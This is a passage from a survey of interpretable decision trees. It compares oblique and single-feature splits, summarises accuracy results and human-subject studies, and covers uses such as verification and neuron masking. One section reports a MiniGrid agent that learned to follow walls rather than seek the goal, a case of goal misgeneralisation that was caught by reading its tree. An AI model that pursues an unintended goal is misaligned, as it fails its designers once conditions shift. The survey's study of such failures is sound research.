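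However, ShapeCART learns step functions rather than cosines, so its one test would need 2ω + 1 bins, and the thresholds between them would still be in the drawing. In the experiments a single test could have up to 64 bins, and the published sizes are mostly depths, which don't include the number of bins. The two-test tree is easier to read if each curve changes direction once or twice, but it may not be if each changes direction 30 times.

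### What curves and pairs add to accuracy

Upadhya and Cohen evaluated these designs on 26 classification datasets. The table gives average test accuracy for trees with up to six levels. Some tests in these trees have three branches instead of two.

| Test at each node | Branches | Greedy tree | After TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, threshold (CART) | 2 | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| One feature, curve | 2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
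| One feature, curve | 3 | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Two features, straight line (BiCART) | 2 | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Two features, curved regions | 2 | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Two features, curved regions | 3 | 91.5% | 92.4% |

Using two features per split instead of one improves accuracy less than the averages suggest. The two-feature averages leave out three datasets on which BiCART ran out of memory, while CART's average includes them. At least two of the three are hard, as CART scored 55.2% on Eucalyptus and 71.5% on Covertype. Whatever it scored on the third (Higgs), CART must have averaged between about 86% and 89% on the other 23 datasets. BiCART's lead is therefore between about one and three and a half points, not 4.5.

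One dataset, Avila, also has a large influence on the single-feature rows. Replacing thresholds with two-way curves raised accuracy on this 12-class dataset from 65.2% to 82.0%, and three-way curves reached 99.7%. Avila accounts for more than half of the average gain from two-way curves and about half of the gain from three-way curves, while most datasets gained much less.

Single-feature curves save about one level. With five levels they averaged 84.9%, close to CART's 85.1% with six, so a tree with at most 31 tests was about as accurate as one with up to 63. For pairs, curved regions save about two levels. With four levels (at most 15 tests) they averaged 89.5%, practically the same as straight lines with six. But this comparison is probably unfair to straight lines, because the published BiCART experiments used 30 to 90 directions per pair, while memory limits restricted Upadhya and Cohen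 to five to eight.

Comparing three-way trees with two-way trees takes similar care. A path with six tests is the same length in both, but a full three-way tree of that depth has 364 tests, while a full two-way tree has 63. The difference doesn't affect an applicant, who reads only one path, but it does affect the auditor, who has to read the whole tree.

The trees produce compact explanations. One tree uses a person's eye movements to predict whether a text is relevant. Its explanation for a prediction has three conditions, of which two are ordinary thresholds and the third is that the title has four or five words. Three of the tree's tests would each need at least three extra splits in an axis-aligned tree. Upadhya and Cohen accept that a curve can take more effort to understand than a threshold, and they did not test how well people understand their trees.

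### Learning the sums and regrowing the tree

Another way to keep a tree small is to let several tests share the same weighted sum. Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, learn a set of sums and then grow a tree that treats each sum as a single feature. Tests on the same sum merge into an interval, just as tests on age do. Training repeats two steps:

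1. Grow a complete tree on the current sums with a version of CART.
2. Keep the tree fixed and improve the weights in the sums by gradient descent, with an ℓ1 penalty to remove features. Then discard the tree and return to the first step.

The second step needs a gradient, so the tree treats each value as if it were spread evenly over a small range. If the range extends one unit on either side and the threshold is 5, a value of 5.4 goes 70% to the upper branch and 30% to the lower. At the end, users can harden the tree so that each value goes to only one branch.

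Good and colleagues multiply the penalty on each sum by the number of training examples that reach the tests using it. This has nearly the same effect as setting α = 1 in Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's method.

The next table compares ordinary decision trees with the hardened trees on learned sums. The accuracies and numbers of tests are averages over ten divisions of the data.

| Dataset | Input columns | Ordinary tree | Tree on learned sums |
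|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 94.7%, 6.4 tests | 96.0%, 7.6 tests |
| Heart disease | 20 | 70.7%, 13.9 tests | 81.2%, 19.4 tests |
| Dry bean | 16 | 91.2%, 99.8 tests | 91.3%, 45.8 tests |
| Wine | 13 | 90.4%, 8.5 tests | 98.3%, 2.0 tests |
| Car | 21 | 97.7%, 95.3 tests | 99.2%, 29.0 tests |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 93.5%, 13.0 tests | 97.2%, 1.3 tests |
| Sonar | 60 | 73.5%, 14.1 tests | 79.9%, 3.9 tests |
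| Pendigits | 16 | 96.4%, 320 tests | 97.6%, 240 tests |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 89.2%, 15.5 tests | 92.0%, 5.5 tests |

The new trees were more accurate on all nine datasets, by an average of 3.9 points, and smaller on seven. But they aren't necessarily shorter to read. On the breast cancer data, each test can sum up to 30 features, so one or two tests may contain more terms than the 13 single-feature tests they replace.

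With a penalty ten times as strong, the sums become short enough to put into words. In one wine tree, low flavanoids, low protein concentration and a low hue value indicate type 3. Among the remaining wines, low proline and low alcohol indicate type 2, and the rest are type 1. Two further features have small weights. This tree classified 97.2% of the test wines correctly, missing one out of about 36.

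Good and colleagues also tried replacing the sums with distances to a prototype, such as a typical type 1 wine. A prototype has 13 values, so the path count is high, but the test is a single idea, whether a wine is similar enough to the prototype. Accuracy was usually a little lower than with sums.

On MNIST, Good and colleagues claim an advantage over TAO because their smallest tree reached 92.19% accuracy with 9 tests, while TAO's smallest reached 89.81% with 16. At a moderate size the two methods perform about the same, with 94.19% for Good and colleagues' tree with 36 tests and 94.31% for TAO's with 37. Their larger trees do better than TAO again, reaching 96.10% with 162 tests. A tree with 1,659 tests reached 97.08% in its soft form but fell to 96.02% after hardening, which is no better than the tree with 162 tests.

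How easy a digit tree is to read also depends on more than the number of tests. Good and colleagues add a penalty that gives neighbouring pixels similar weights, since they expect people to recognise smooth shapes more easily than scattered dots. They also fix every threshold at zero, so each test checks only whether the ink matches the positive or the negative shape better.

Because CART makes the most informative splits first, the regrown trees tend to separate obvious groups near the top. On Fashion-MNIST, tops, bottoms, shoes and bags each got their own subtree. Good and colleagues say they don't see this in other oblique trees and give a TAO tree as an example. But the root of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's later TAO tree, which uses learned features, also puts shoes and bags on one side and most clothing on the other. Regrowing the trees makes training slow.

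### Sums at the end of the path

ICCTs test one feature at each split and use weighted sums of features only in the leaves. Paleja and colleagues measured the benefit of longer sums in the lunar lander simulation, using trees with eight leaves. Each leaf has a separate weighted sum for each of the two engines it controls. The trees differ only in how many features each sum may use.

| Features per sum | Feature terms on a path | Average return |
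|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 tests + 2 in the leaf = 5 | 190.1 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 258.4 |
| 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 275.8 |
| All 8 | 3 + 16 = 19 | 300.5 |

The second feature raises the average by 68 points, past the 200 needed for a successful landing, and lengthens the path by two terms. Going from three features to all eight adds ten more terms but only 25 points.

When each sum uses only one feature, a path is short enough to quote in full. In one such path, if the lander's left leg is off the ground, its horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and its angular velocity is above zero, then the main engine's thrust is 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines' thrust is 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.

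These results don't cover weighted sums in the tests, because the routing never changed. They also don't hold for every task. On the figure-8 road, trees with one feature per sum averaged 1,072, while trees with all the features averaged only 994.

### When the sum already has a meaning

In some fields, people already use weighted totals and know what they stand for. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) studies the maintenance of steel bridges. Inspectors record what share of a girder is in each of four condition states, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Agencies often combine the shares into a bridge health index and act when it gets too low. California, for example, flags bridges with an index below 70. An oblique test on the four shares also compares a weighted total with a threshold, and the units match because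 all the features are shares of the same girder.

Moayyedi and Yang trained a soft tree with 1,023 tests to choose a yearly action that keeps long-term costs and risks low. They used an ℓ1 penalty and made the routing gradually steeper. In a separate trial on artificial data, this gradual change reduced the accuracy lost in hardening from about 7 points to 0.05. After hardening the bridge tree, they removed tests without meaningful weights, paths that no input could follow, and tests whose two branches gave the same answer. Only one test was left, where s_1 and s_2 are the shares in states 1 and 2:

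repair if 5.72·s_1 − 0.663·s_2 ≤ 3.88, and otherwise only maintain

Over 1,000 simulated bridges, this rule cost an average of 1,594 units per girder element, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. In another comparison it cost 1,591, while two conventional optimised policies cost 1,759 and 2,133. The rule depends on the simulation's assumptions about decay and prices, and Moayyedi and Yang warn against using it on real bridges until the bridges' owners have checked those assumptions.

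The rule is short enough to check by hand. Rearranged, it is to maintain only if s_1 is above 0.68 + 0.12·s_2. Since the shares can't add up to more than 1, the threshold for s_1 always lies between 68% and 71%. The oblique test is therefore almost a single-feature test, which is to repair unless at least about 70% of the girder is in the best state. Moayyedi and Yang's looser summary is that maintenance may be enough when state 1 is more common than state 2, but under the rule a girder with 60% in state 1 and 40% in state 2 gets a repair.

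The sum also isn't quite a health index, which should fall as a girder decays, because state 2 has a negative weight while states 3 and 4 have zero weight. A girder with 70% in state 1 and 30% in state 2 gets a repair, but one with 70% in state 1 and 30% in state 4, the worst state, gets only maintenance. Moayyedi and Yang show how an agency could add its own rule at the top of the tree. Their example covers this case by requiring rehabilitation, which is more thorough than repair, whenever more than 10% of the girder is in state 4.

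## Which kinds of test people can follow

The number of tests and features on a path measures how much a reader has to work through, but only experiments with people can show whether readers reach the right answer. Most of these experiments test simulatability by asking participants to work out a model's prediction for a given input. Some experimenters then change the input slightly and ask whether the prediction changes. Others set a counterfactual task, in which participants look for a change that would reverse the prediction, as a rejected loan applicant might when deciding what to do differently.

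Readers apply a rule to follow an axis-aligned test and weights to follow an oblique one. Researchers who don't work on neural trees have compared rules with weights, usually in the form of a small decision tree and a linear classifier such as logistic regression. A linear classifier outputs "yes" when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it is an oblique tree with one test and two leaves.

### One weighted sum against a tree of thresholds

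Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two were worksheets with a blank for every multiplication and sum. After working out the prediction for one input, participants saw a slightly different input and had to give its prediction without blanks to fill in. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

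| Share of participants who were right | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77.1% | 63.7% | 59.8% |
| Changed input | 77.3% | 62.3% | 53.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 45.7% | 36.2% |

The tree's lead over logistic regression is far too large to be chance, and correcting for guessing makes it larger. If everyone who failed to follow a model guessed, about 54% of participants followed the tree on the original input, and only 27% followed logistic regression's weighted sum.

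People did better with the tree than with the weighted sum, even though the data should have favoured the weighted sum. Slack and colleagues made four artificial datasets that all three models could classify perfectly. In three of them, they rotated the boundary between the classes, which forces an axis-aligned tree to use a staircase-shaped boundary.

However, the worksheet for logistic regression was harder than an oblique test needs to be. Participants had to put their total into the formula 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so a reader of an oblique test can skip this step. This extra step probably caused some of the errors. The features were also identified only by letters, with values such as −218, so participants couldn't use common sense to catch a mistake.

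Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In their example, a path that ends at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one that ends at depth 10 takes 32. People's accuracy with trees fell as this count rose. This gives some support to the other side, because it suggests that a longer staircase of easy tests is harder to follow, even for someone who reads only one path. The other two models showed no clear trend, but their counts covered a much narrower range.

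### Reading rules and remembering weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used real data and got a more mixed result. They trained one neural network to predict wine quality from six chemical measurements, and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by six physical attributes. Participants predicted the network's output using a simpler model that imitated it. One group saw a tree with two or three levels of tests, another saw a linear model with three or six weights, and a third saw a random mixture of both.

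The experiment had 340 participants and more than 27,000 trials. Each person made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to reverse the network's decision by changing one attribute. In some trials the explanation was hidden, so people had to rely on memory. The simpler models agreed with the network on 90% of the examples, so even someone who read them perfectly could expect to score only about 90%.

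On mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. On wine, the two groups did not clearly differ while the explanation was visible. When the explanation was hidden, the rules group fell to 63.9% on both datasets, from 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset, and the weights group still scored 72.3% on wine.

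Comments from 24 students who thought aloud during similar tasks in an earlier session help explain this. Many of the students who were shown weights did little arithmetic. They remembered that alcohol pushes the prediction one way and vinegar taint the other, then looked at bars that showed whether each value was high or low. A rough memory is enough for this, but following a tree requires remembering exactly which attribute comes next and what its threshold is. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

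Rough impressions also have limits, and one student found it hard to decide whenever the total was close to zero. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of their participants, and its accuracy correlated closely with theirs (0.91). On wine, simulated readers who judged by impression were right 73.3% of the time, while those who tried approximate arithmetic were right 48.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On mushrooms, where the weights were smaller and the sums easier, arithmetic was right 62.7% of the time and impressions 52.8%.

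Weights had their largest advantage in the counterfactual task on wine, where people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. This advantage may not carry over to neural trees. People given rules tended to make small changes, probably moving a value just past a threshold they remembered. But that threshold came from a model imitating the network, and the network's own boundary was often somewhere else. If the tree itself makes the decision, crossing a threshold on the path sends the input down another branch.

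The number of weights and the depth of the tree had no significant effect, but the study compared only three weights with six, while some "sparse" tests use 219 features. Another 300 people failed the screening questions about the interface and the explanations, so the results describe only about half of those who tried to take part.

### From one sum to a tree of sums

To follow an oblique tree, the reader has to evaluate a weighted sum at every node and then take the correct branch. A rough estimate of the sum is good enough when it is far from the threshold, but each further test is another chance that the sum will be too close to the threshold for an estimate to settle.

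Suppose a reader gets each weighted sum right 90% of the time. On a path with three weighted sums, they get all three right 73% of the time. On a path with eight single-feature tests, they do about as well if they get each comparison right 96% of the time. If they get each comparison right 99% of the time, they get all eight right 92% of the time. The choice between a few complex tests and many simple ones therefore depends on how often people make mistakes on each kind of test, which neither experiment measured.

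The two experiments also suggest that the kind of test people follow best depends on how they use the tree. Someone who can look at the tree and has time to check each step is like Slack and colleagues' participants, who did better with thresholds. A loan officer who handles dozens of applications a day and no longer looks at the diagram is more like the people whose explanation was hidden. The officer may find it easier to remember a short sum that weighs income against debt than a series of thresholds.

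### Trees for control tasks

Researchers who build neural trees have run smaller studies, and they have mostly chosen an easier comparison.

Silva and colleagues tested 15 people on policies for balancing a pole on a cart. Each person saw a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a simplified neural network, and predicted what each would do in five situations. People rated the tree and the list as significantly easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished significantly faster with them. The main results cover ratings and time but not how many predictions were right.

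Silva and colleagues made the network much simpler than a real one by limiting its weights to two possible values and removing its activation functions, which leaves little more than adding up inputs. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

Paleja and colleagues ran a similar study of ICCTs with 34 people. Participants calculated a simulated car's acceleration and lane change using a tree, the same tree written out as a paragraph, or a neural network. Each person gave six answers per model, two for each of three inputs. On the simulation of Interstate 94, people were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph, and rated both as more interpretable. There was no significant difference between the tree and the paragraph.

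People didn't improve with practice; they were most accurate and fastest on the first input, perhaps because they grew tired or because that question was easier. Showing them a picture of the traffic didn't help either. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how interpretability depends on the depth of the tree and the length of the sums in its leaves.

Both groups compared trees only with networks, so their results are not evidence that single-feature tests are easier to follow than short weighted sums. They show that people can use small hard trees, which both sides of the dispute over splits already assume.

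Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, compared ways of presenting the same policy, without including the network. The 231 participants watched clips of a simulated car on a highway and predicted its next actions in four situations. They then made the same four predictions again with an explanation in one of four formats: a tree, a program of if-else statements, a prose description, or a tidier version of that description.

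People with the tree answered about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with either text, yet people rated the tidier text as more useful. Participants with little computer science experience, however, predicted better with the tidier text than with the tree. Many people also disliked the program, and one called it "functionally useless".

The tree in this study may not have been trained. It came from a collection that online workers wrote by filling in diagrams with up to 15 boxes. This matters little for a comparison of formats. The format that people found most useful was not the one that helped most of them predict correctly, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings. The written version did relatively better in Paleja and colleagues' study, perhaps because they generated it directly from the tree's rules, with one part for each leaf.

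The newest study of this kind gives the least evidence. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained an ordinary decision tree to copy a neural network that plays Ms. Pac-Man, then asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four situations. They did not test a second model for comparison, and they reported the results only as charts. The tree printed in the paper first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the published questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, so participants may have worked with a different tree.

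Qian and colleagues' tree tests 16 numbers that a convolutional network computes from the screen. They acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning, but conclude that their method preserves human comprehension. Even a perfect score would show only that people can compare a number with a threshold.

### Surveys on neural-backed trees

For image classifiers, nobody expects people to work out the prediction by hand. Experimenters ask instead whether an explanation helps people judge a prediction.

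Wan and colleagues ran three surveys on neural-backed trees. In one, participants had to pick out which of three images the model had misclassified. Some saw the tree's path without its final step, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)". Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network. Participants who saw the tree's path gave 237 correct answers out of 600, compared with 87 out of 600 for those who saw saliency maps.

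Picking one of three images at random would give about 200 right answers. People with the tree did only slightly better than that, and people with saliency maps did far worse, which suggests that the maps misled them. Wan and colleagues describe the result with the tree as nearly three times better than the result with the maps. Part of the difficulty was unavoidable, because participants couldn't see the tree's final step, where about 37% of its errors happened.

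In another survey, people classified images so blurred that only 27.2% of answers were right without help. Wan and colleagues then showed them two predictions, one from the original network with its confidence and one from the tree with its path. The two predictions always disagreed. Each was right in 30% of cases, and both were wrong in the other 40%. With these predictions, people's accuracy rose to 42.5%. They followed the tree in 312 of 600 answers and the network in 167.

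Wan and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but the tree was right no more often than the network, so the extra trust was undeserved. In the remaining survey, too, a path of sensible categories seemed to persuade people whether or not it led to the right answer. Of those with a preference, 65.9% trusted the tree's path more than a saliency map, and the share rose to 73.5% for images that both models had misclassified.

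### People and ProtoTree's patches

ProtoTree should be easier to check, because each of its tests shows a patch of a real photograph. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* on bird species, with 50 people in each experiment. The full tree, with 511 nodes and up to ten steps, overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so participants in the main experiment saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. For each, they judged whether the patch was present in the photograph being classified, and their two answers led to one of four species.

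Participants reached the right species in 33.8% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model had classified all of these photographs correctly. In another experiment, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They accepted 66.0% of ProtoTree's correct predictions and 62.8% of its wrong ones. Overall, their judgments were not significantly more accurate than random guessing.

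People had trouble with the individual tests rather than the tree structure. Kim and colleagues also gave participants a simple decision tree and asked whether its predictions were right, and the average score was 86.5%. But when people rated how similar a patch was to the matching part of the photograph, their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores, so they and the model were evidently comparing different things in the same patches.

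This is strong evidence that a tree can be readable even when its tests are not. A participant could know exactly what to do after answering "present" or "absent" and still have no reliable way to tell which answer the model would give.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design of HIVE on several grounds:

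- People disagree about what the points on a rating scale mean, so detailed ratings of similarity are unreliable.
- The rectangles that mark each patch can be misleading. In one example, the model responded to the background, but the rectangle also took in part of the bird.
- HIVE judged the patches by whether people found the right species, although nothing suggested that they knew how 200 kinds of birds differ.
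- Participants didn't see the model's similarity scores, and they saw patches grouped by class, which is not how many of these models work.
- The experiments covered only two models of this type and one dataset.

The points about ratings and rectangles make the 0.06 correlation weaker evidence. If one person's "somewhat similar" is another's "very similar", the correlation falls even when people broadly agree with the model. If the rectangle shows the wrong area, people are rating something that the model didn't compare. But the rating scale can't explain the 33.8%, because in that task people only had to judge whether something was present or absent.

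The other objections are weaker for ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues chose unfamiliar birds and hid the species names so that people would have to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge. The objection about grouping patches by class fits the ProtoPNet task better than the ProtoTree task, in which people followed the last branches of the tree.

Davoodi and colleagues propose asking separately whether a patch makes sense, whether the matching area resembles it, and whether the decision follows from the matches. They also outline the exact area the model responds to, and ask people to choose between two patches instead of rating each one. This would show more clearly which step people fail to understand.

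As with the neural-backed trees, HIVE's participants valued explanations that had done little to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Across all the methods tested, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

### When a clear model hides its mistakes

Someone who can reproduce a model's prediction may still fail to notice that it is clearly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed this through a series of experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction.

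As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded them. For example, someone multiplying the number of bathrooms by its weight may not notice that the number is implausible for an apartment.

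The model was a weighted sum, so the result applies most directly to oblique tests. Whether single-feature tests have the same effect is unknown. Eight easy comparisons could leave a reader more attention for the case, or could lead the reader to just tick off steps. Most studies of trees measure simulatability, but measuring simulatability alone would not reveal the problem in either case.

### The missing comparison

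None of these researchers showed the same people an axis-aligned tree and an oblique tree for the same data. Slack and colleagues came closest, but they asked people to follow a single weighted sum rather than a tree of such sums.

The trees should come from the same training method, such as TAO, which can train both axis-aligned and oblique trees. They should also be about equally accurate, which would usually make the axis-aligned tree larger, as it would be in practice. Supporters of oblique splits mainly defend short sums, so a third tree could limit each test to two features and a fourth could use long sums. The features should have names and units. Some tests should combine features with the same unit, such as income and debt, and others should combine features with different units, such as balance and age.

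Each person should use more than one kind of tree, in random order and on different data, so that nobody carries over a rule already learned. The tasks should include:

1. predicting the outcome for one applicant, with the tree in view and later from memory
2. finding a change that would reverse a rejection
3. describing the tree's overall policy in a sentence or two
4. finding a planted error, such as a test with its branches swapped

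An eight-level axis-aligned tree might do best on the first task, where people read only one path, and a small oblique tree on the third, where "lend if income exceeds debt" is the whole answer. Recording each branch a person takes, as well as the final answer, would show how often people make mistakes on each kind of test.

The experiment would have to be large. If each person answered one question about one tree, it would need about 600 people per tree to reliably distinguish 77% accuracy from 70%. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but probably not to the 15 or 34 people in the studies of hardened trees and ICCTs. Those studies could be small because the gap between a tree and a network is wide.

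## What reading the tree has made possible

Studies with participants show whether people can follow a tree, but interpretability can also be judged by what researchers have been able to do because a model was a tree. They have caught an agent with the wrong goal, located neurons that control an image classifier's predictions, and improved trained control policies. They have also shown that a safety property can be far quicker to check on a tree than on a neural network. Of these uses, only the fastest version of that check requires single-feature tests. Researchers found the neurons using oblique trees, and both axis-aligned and oblique splits helped to improve policies. All of these demonstrations used small problems.

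### An agent that learned the wrong goal

In DistShift, a MiniGrid puzzle, the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree that solved the puzzle consistently. Its average return was 0.939, close to the neural network's 0.951, so the score did not reveal a problem.

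The agent sees a block of 3 × 3 squares, and each node tests whether a particular object is in one of them. Reading the tree showed that it did little more than make the agent follow the wall, by keeping an empty space on its left, and avoid stepping into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava or for heading towards the goal. In the training layout, following the wall was enough to reach the goal. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acquires a reliable skill but uses it to pursue something its designers didn't intend.

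When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it on randomly varied layouts. With the new tree, the agent avoids lava and walls, recognises the goal and walks into it, and it solved the randomised puzzle. Their main results show the paths the agent takes with each tree in an example layout, but not how often each tree succeeds.

Ordinary testing would very probably have found the same fault if someone had thought to move the goal. Black-box policies failed in the same way on the new layouts, and the designers of DistShift built it to test for misgeneralisation. Moving a goal square is simple, although Marton and colleagues argue that the fault might go unnoticed in a black box because finding it would require external tools or complex test cases. The advantage of reading the tree was learning which test to run. That would be more useful for a driving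 policy, where too many things vary to test every combination, although the tree would probably be larger and harder to read.

With SYMPOL, the tree is the policy, so a fault in the tree is a fault in the policy. A tree distilled from the network might have been just as readable, but it can behave differently from the network once the goal moves, so its faults may not be the network's. On DistShift, distilled trees matched the network's return (0.952 for trees with five levels and 0.954 for trees with eight), but only the training layout was used to measure those returns.

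MiniGrid puzzles suit single-feature tests, and Marton and colleagues didn't test whether a sparse oblique tree would have exposed the fault as clearly.

### Neurons that switch a class on or off

Hada and colleagues used a sparse oblique tree to study VGG16, an already trained network. The tree replaces the network's last layers and uses 1,366 of the 8,192 neurons that feed them. When the researchers switched off the other 6,826 neurons in the original network, it classified images about as well as before.

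The tree's weights also made it possible to design masks that change the outputs of selected neurons. The method relies on the neurons' outputs never being negative and the tree's thresholds being practically zero. A node therefore sends an image right if its weighted sum of these outputs is positive and left if it is negative.

Suppose a node has weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 on three neurons, whose outputs for one image are 2, 1 and 3. The sum is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3, so the image goes right. Setting the first and third outputs to zero leaves −0.3, and the image goes left. The same mask works for any image, because the remaining term can't be positive. The mask also adds a small amount to the second neuron's output so that the term can't be zero.

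Hada and colleagues force every image into one class by combining the masks for all the nodes on the path to that class's leaf. They suppress a class by masking the node just above each of its leaves. They can turn one class into another if the two have neighbouring leaves.

A mask that forces the tree to predict a class is certain to work in the tree, but it may not work in the original network, because the tree only approximates that network's last layers. Hada and colleagues therefore tested the masks on the network itself, using all the training and test images. They published the results as coloured grids, so exact success rates aren't available.

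| Purpose of the mask | VGG16, 16 classes of photographs | LeNet-5, ten handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Force all images into one class | Worked for every class | Worked for every digit |
| Suppress one class | Generally worked, but better for some classes than others | Generally worked, but some images kept their class |
| Turn one class into another | Worked for most images in the selected pairs | Worked well, but also changed a few images of other digits |
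| Neurons that the mask needs | About 200 of 8,192 | About 40 of 800 |

Forcing all images into one class is the weakest evidence that the tree has found special neurons. As Hada and colleagues note, replacing every image's features with the same list of values would also put all images in one class. Suppressing one class while leaving the others mostly intact is stronger evidence, because it requires neurons that matter mainly for that class.

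Still, even forcing a class doesn't work with every model. The researchers made the same kind of mask from a sparse linear classifier and from an axis-aligned CART tree, and both failed. The linear classifier failed for every class even though its test error was only about two points higher than the oblique tree's, so being sparse and fairly accurate isn't enough for a model to produce a working mask.

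CART's failure is limited evidence against single-feature splits, because that tree misclassified 21% of the test images and so imitated the network poorly. The masking method also suits oblique trees better than axis-aligned ones. If a node tests whether one neuron's output is above 0.7, setting the output to zero always sends the image down the same branch, but sending it down the other requires raising the output. A fairer comparison would use an axis-aligned tree trained with TAO and masks designed for its thresholds.

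Hada and colleagues got similar masks from trees with five random starts, but they didn't check whether retraining the network would change the result. They also noticed that one tree grouped classes by their usual surroundings, with school buses and sports cars alongside airliners, and bald eagles alongside killer whales and ships. They suggest that the network might therefore misclassify an eagle standing on a road, which someone could test with photographs.

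Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán repeated the masking on Fashion-MNIST and used a tree to find a change in the pixels that corrected one of the original network's mistakes. Both the network and the tree had classified an oddly shaped bag as a shoe. The bag lacked the top left corner that the tree uses to tell bags from sneakers. When the researchers drew the corner in, both models classified the bag correctly, though this is only one image.

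### Proving what a policy can never do

A proof covers every input, including those no one has tested. Paleja and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to be sure that a car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 metres.

With a small axis-aligned tree, it is easy to check that a car's acceleration stays below 5 m/s² whenever a person is within 5 metres. Suppose the root tests whether the nearest person is more than 8 metres away, and if so the car accelerates at 6 m/s². Otherwise a second node tests whether the speed is above 10 m/s, and the tree outputs −4 m/s² if it is and 1 m/s² if it isn't. When a person is within 5 metres, only the −4 and 1 leaves are reachable. Both are below 5, so the property holds for every possible input.

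The general method starts with a box that contains all inputs. Each test splits a box along one feature, so every leaf ends up with its own box. The checker compares each leaf's box with the input range of interest, one feature at a time, and looks at the outputs of the leaves whose boxes overlap it. For n tests and d features, the work grows in proportion to n × d.

This also holds when the leaves are linear. To find a leaf's largest output, the checker sets each feature with a positive weight to the top of its range and each feature with a negative weight to the bottom.

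Engineers can also use the tree to find the smallest input change that could produce an unwanted output. If reaching a leaf with that output requires changing one feature by 2 and another by 5, the input must change by 5, measured by the largest change in any feature. Paleja and colleagues' published formula takes the smallest value, which would give 2. Taking the largest corrects the formula without affecting the running time.

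A ReLU network is harder to check than a tree because it may compute a different linear function for every on-off pattern of its units, and fifty units have about a million billion patterns. Paleja and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking such a network is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case in polynomial time.

This is a worst-case claim, and a small network may still be quick to check. The smallest network in the Interstate 94 comparison was about as small as the best ICCT, so the tree's advantage there may be slight. "Linear" also means linear in the size of the tree, and a small network such as Lee and Jaakkola's can be equivalent to an enormous tree, so converting a network into a tree may not make it easier to check.

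A tree can be easy to verify without being readable. Marton and colleagues point out that VIPER learns trees with about 1,000 nodes, which are better suited to systematic verification than to interpretation.

The box method works only when each test uses a single feature. Oblique tests give a leaf's region slanted sides, so the checker can't compare ranges one feature at a time. For each leaf, it would have to solve a linear programme, which means finding the largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. This is slower, but the time still grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so a hard oblique tree remains much easier to check than a network in the worst case.

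Placing the tree on a backbone removes most of this advantage. The checker can quickly prove that all features within certain ranges lead to "bag", but an engineer wants to know whether every slightly altered photograph of a bag does. That requires analysing the backbone, itself a neural network, to find which features those photographs can produce. The checker could instead allow for a wider range of features than the backbone produces. A proof would still be valid, but many safe models would fail the check because of features that no photograph produces.

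Paleja and colleagues base their argument on an analysis of running time, not a demonstration on real roads. Even a proven limit on acceleration doesn't guarantee that the car avoids people, because that also depends on how the car and the people move.

### Oblique copies of trained policies

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, July 2026) presented a method for copying trained control policies into oblique trees. The method records the states that a policy visits, samples new states near them, and runs the policy on each to get its action. It then grows a tree with a linear model in every leaf, merges neighbouring leaves that can share a model, and writes the result as rules. Finally, DAgger refines the copy.

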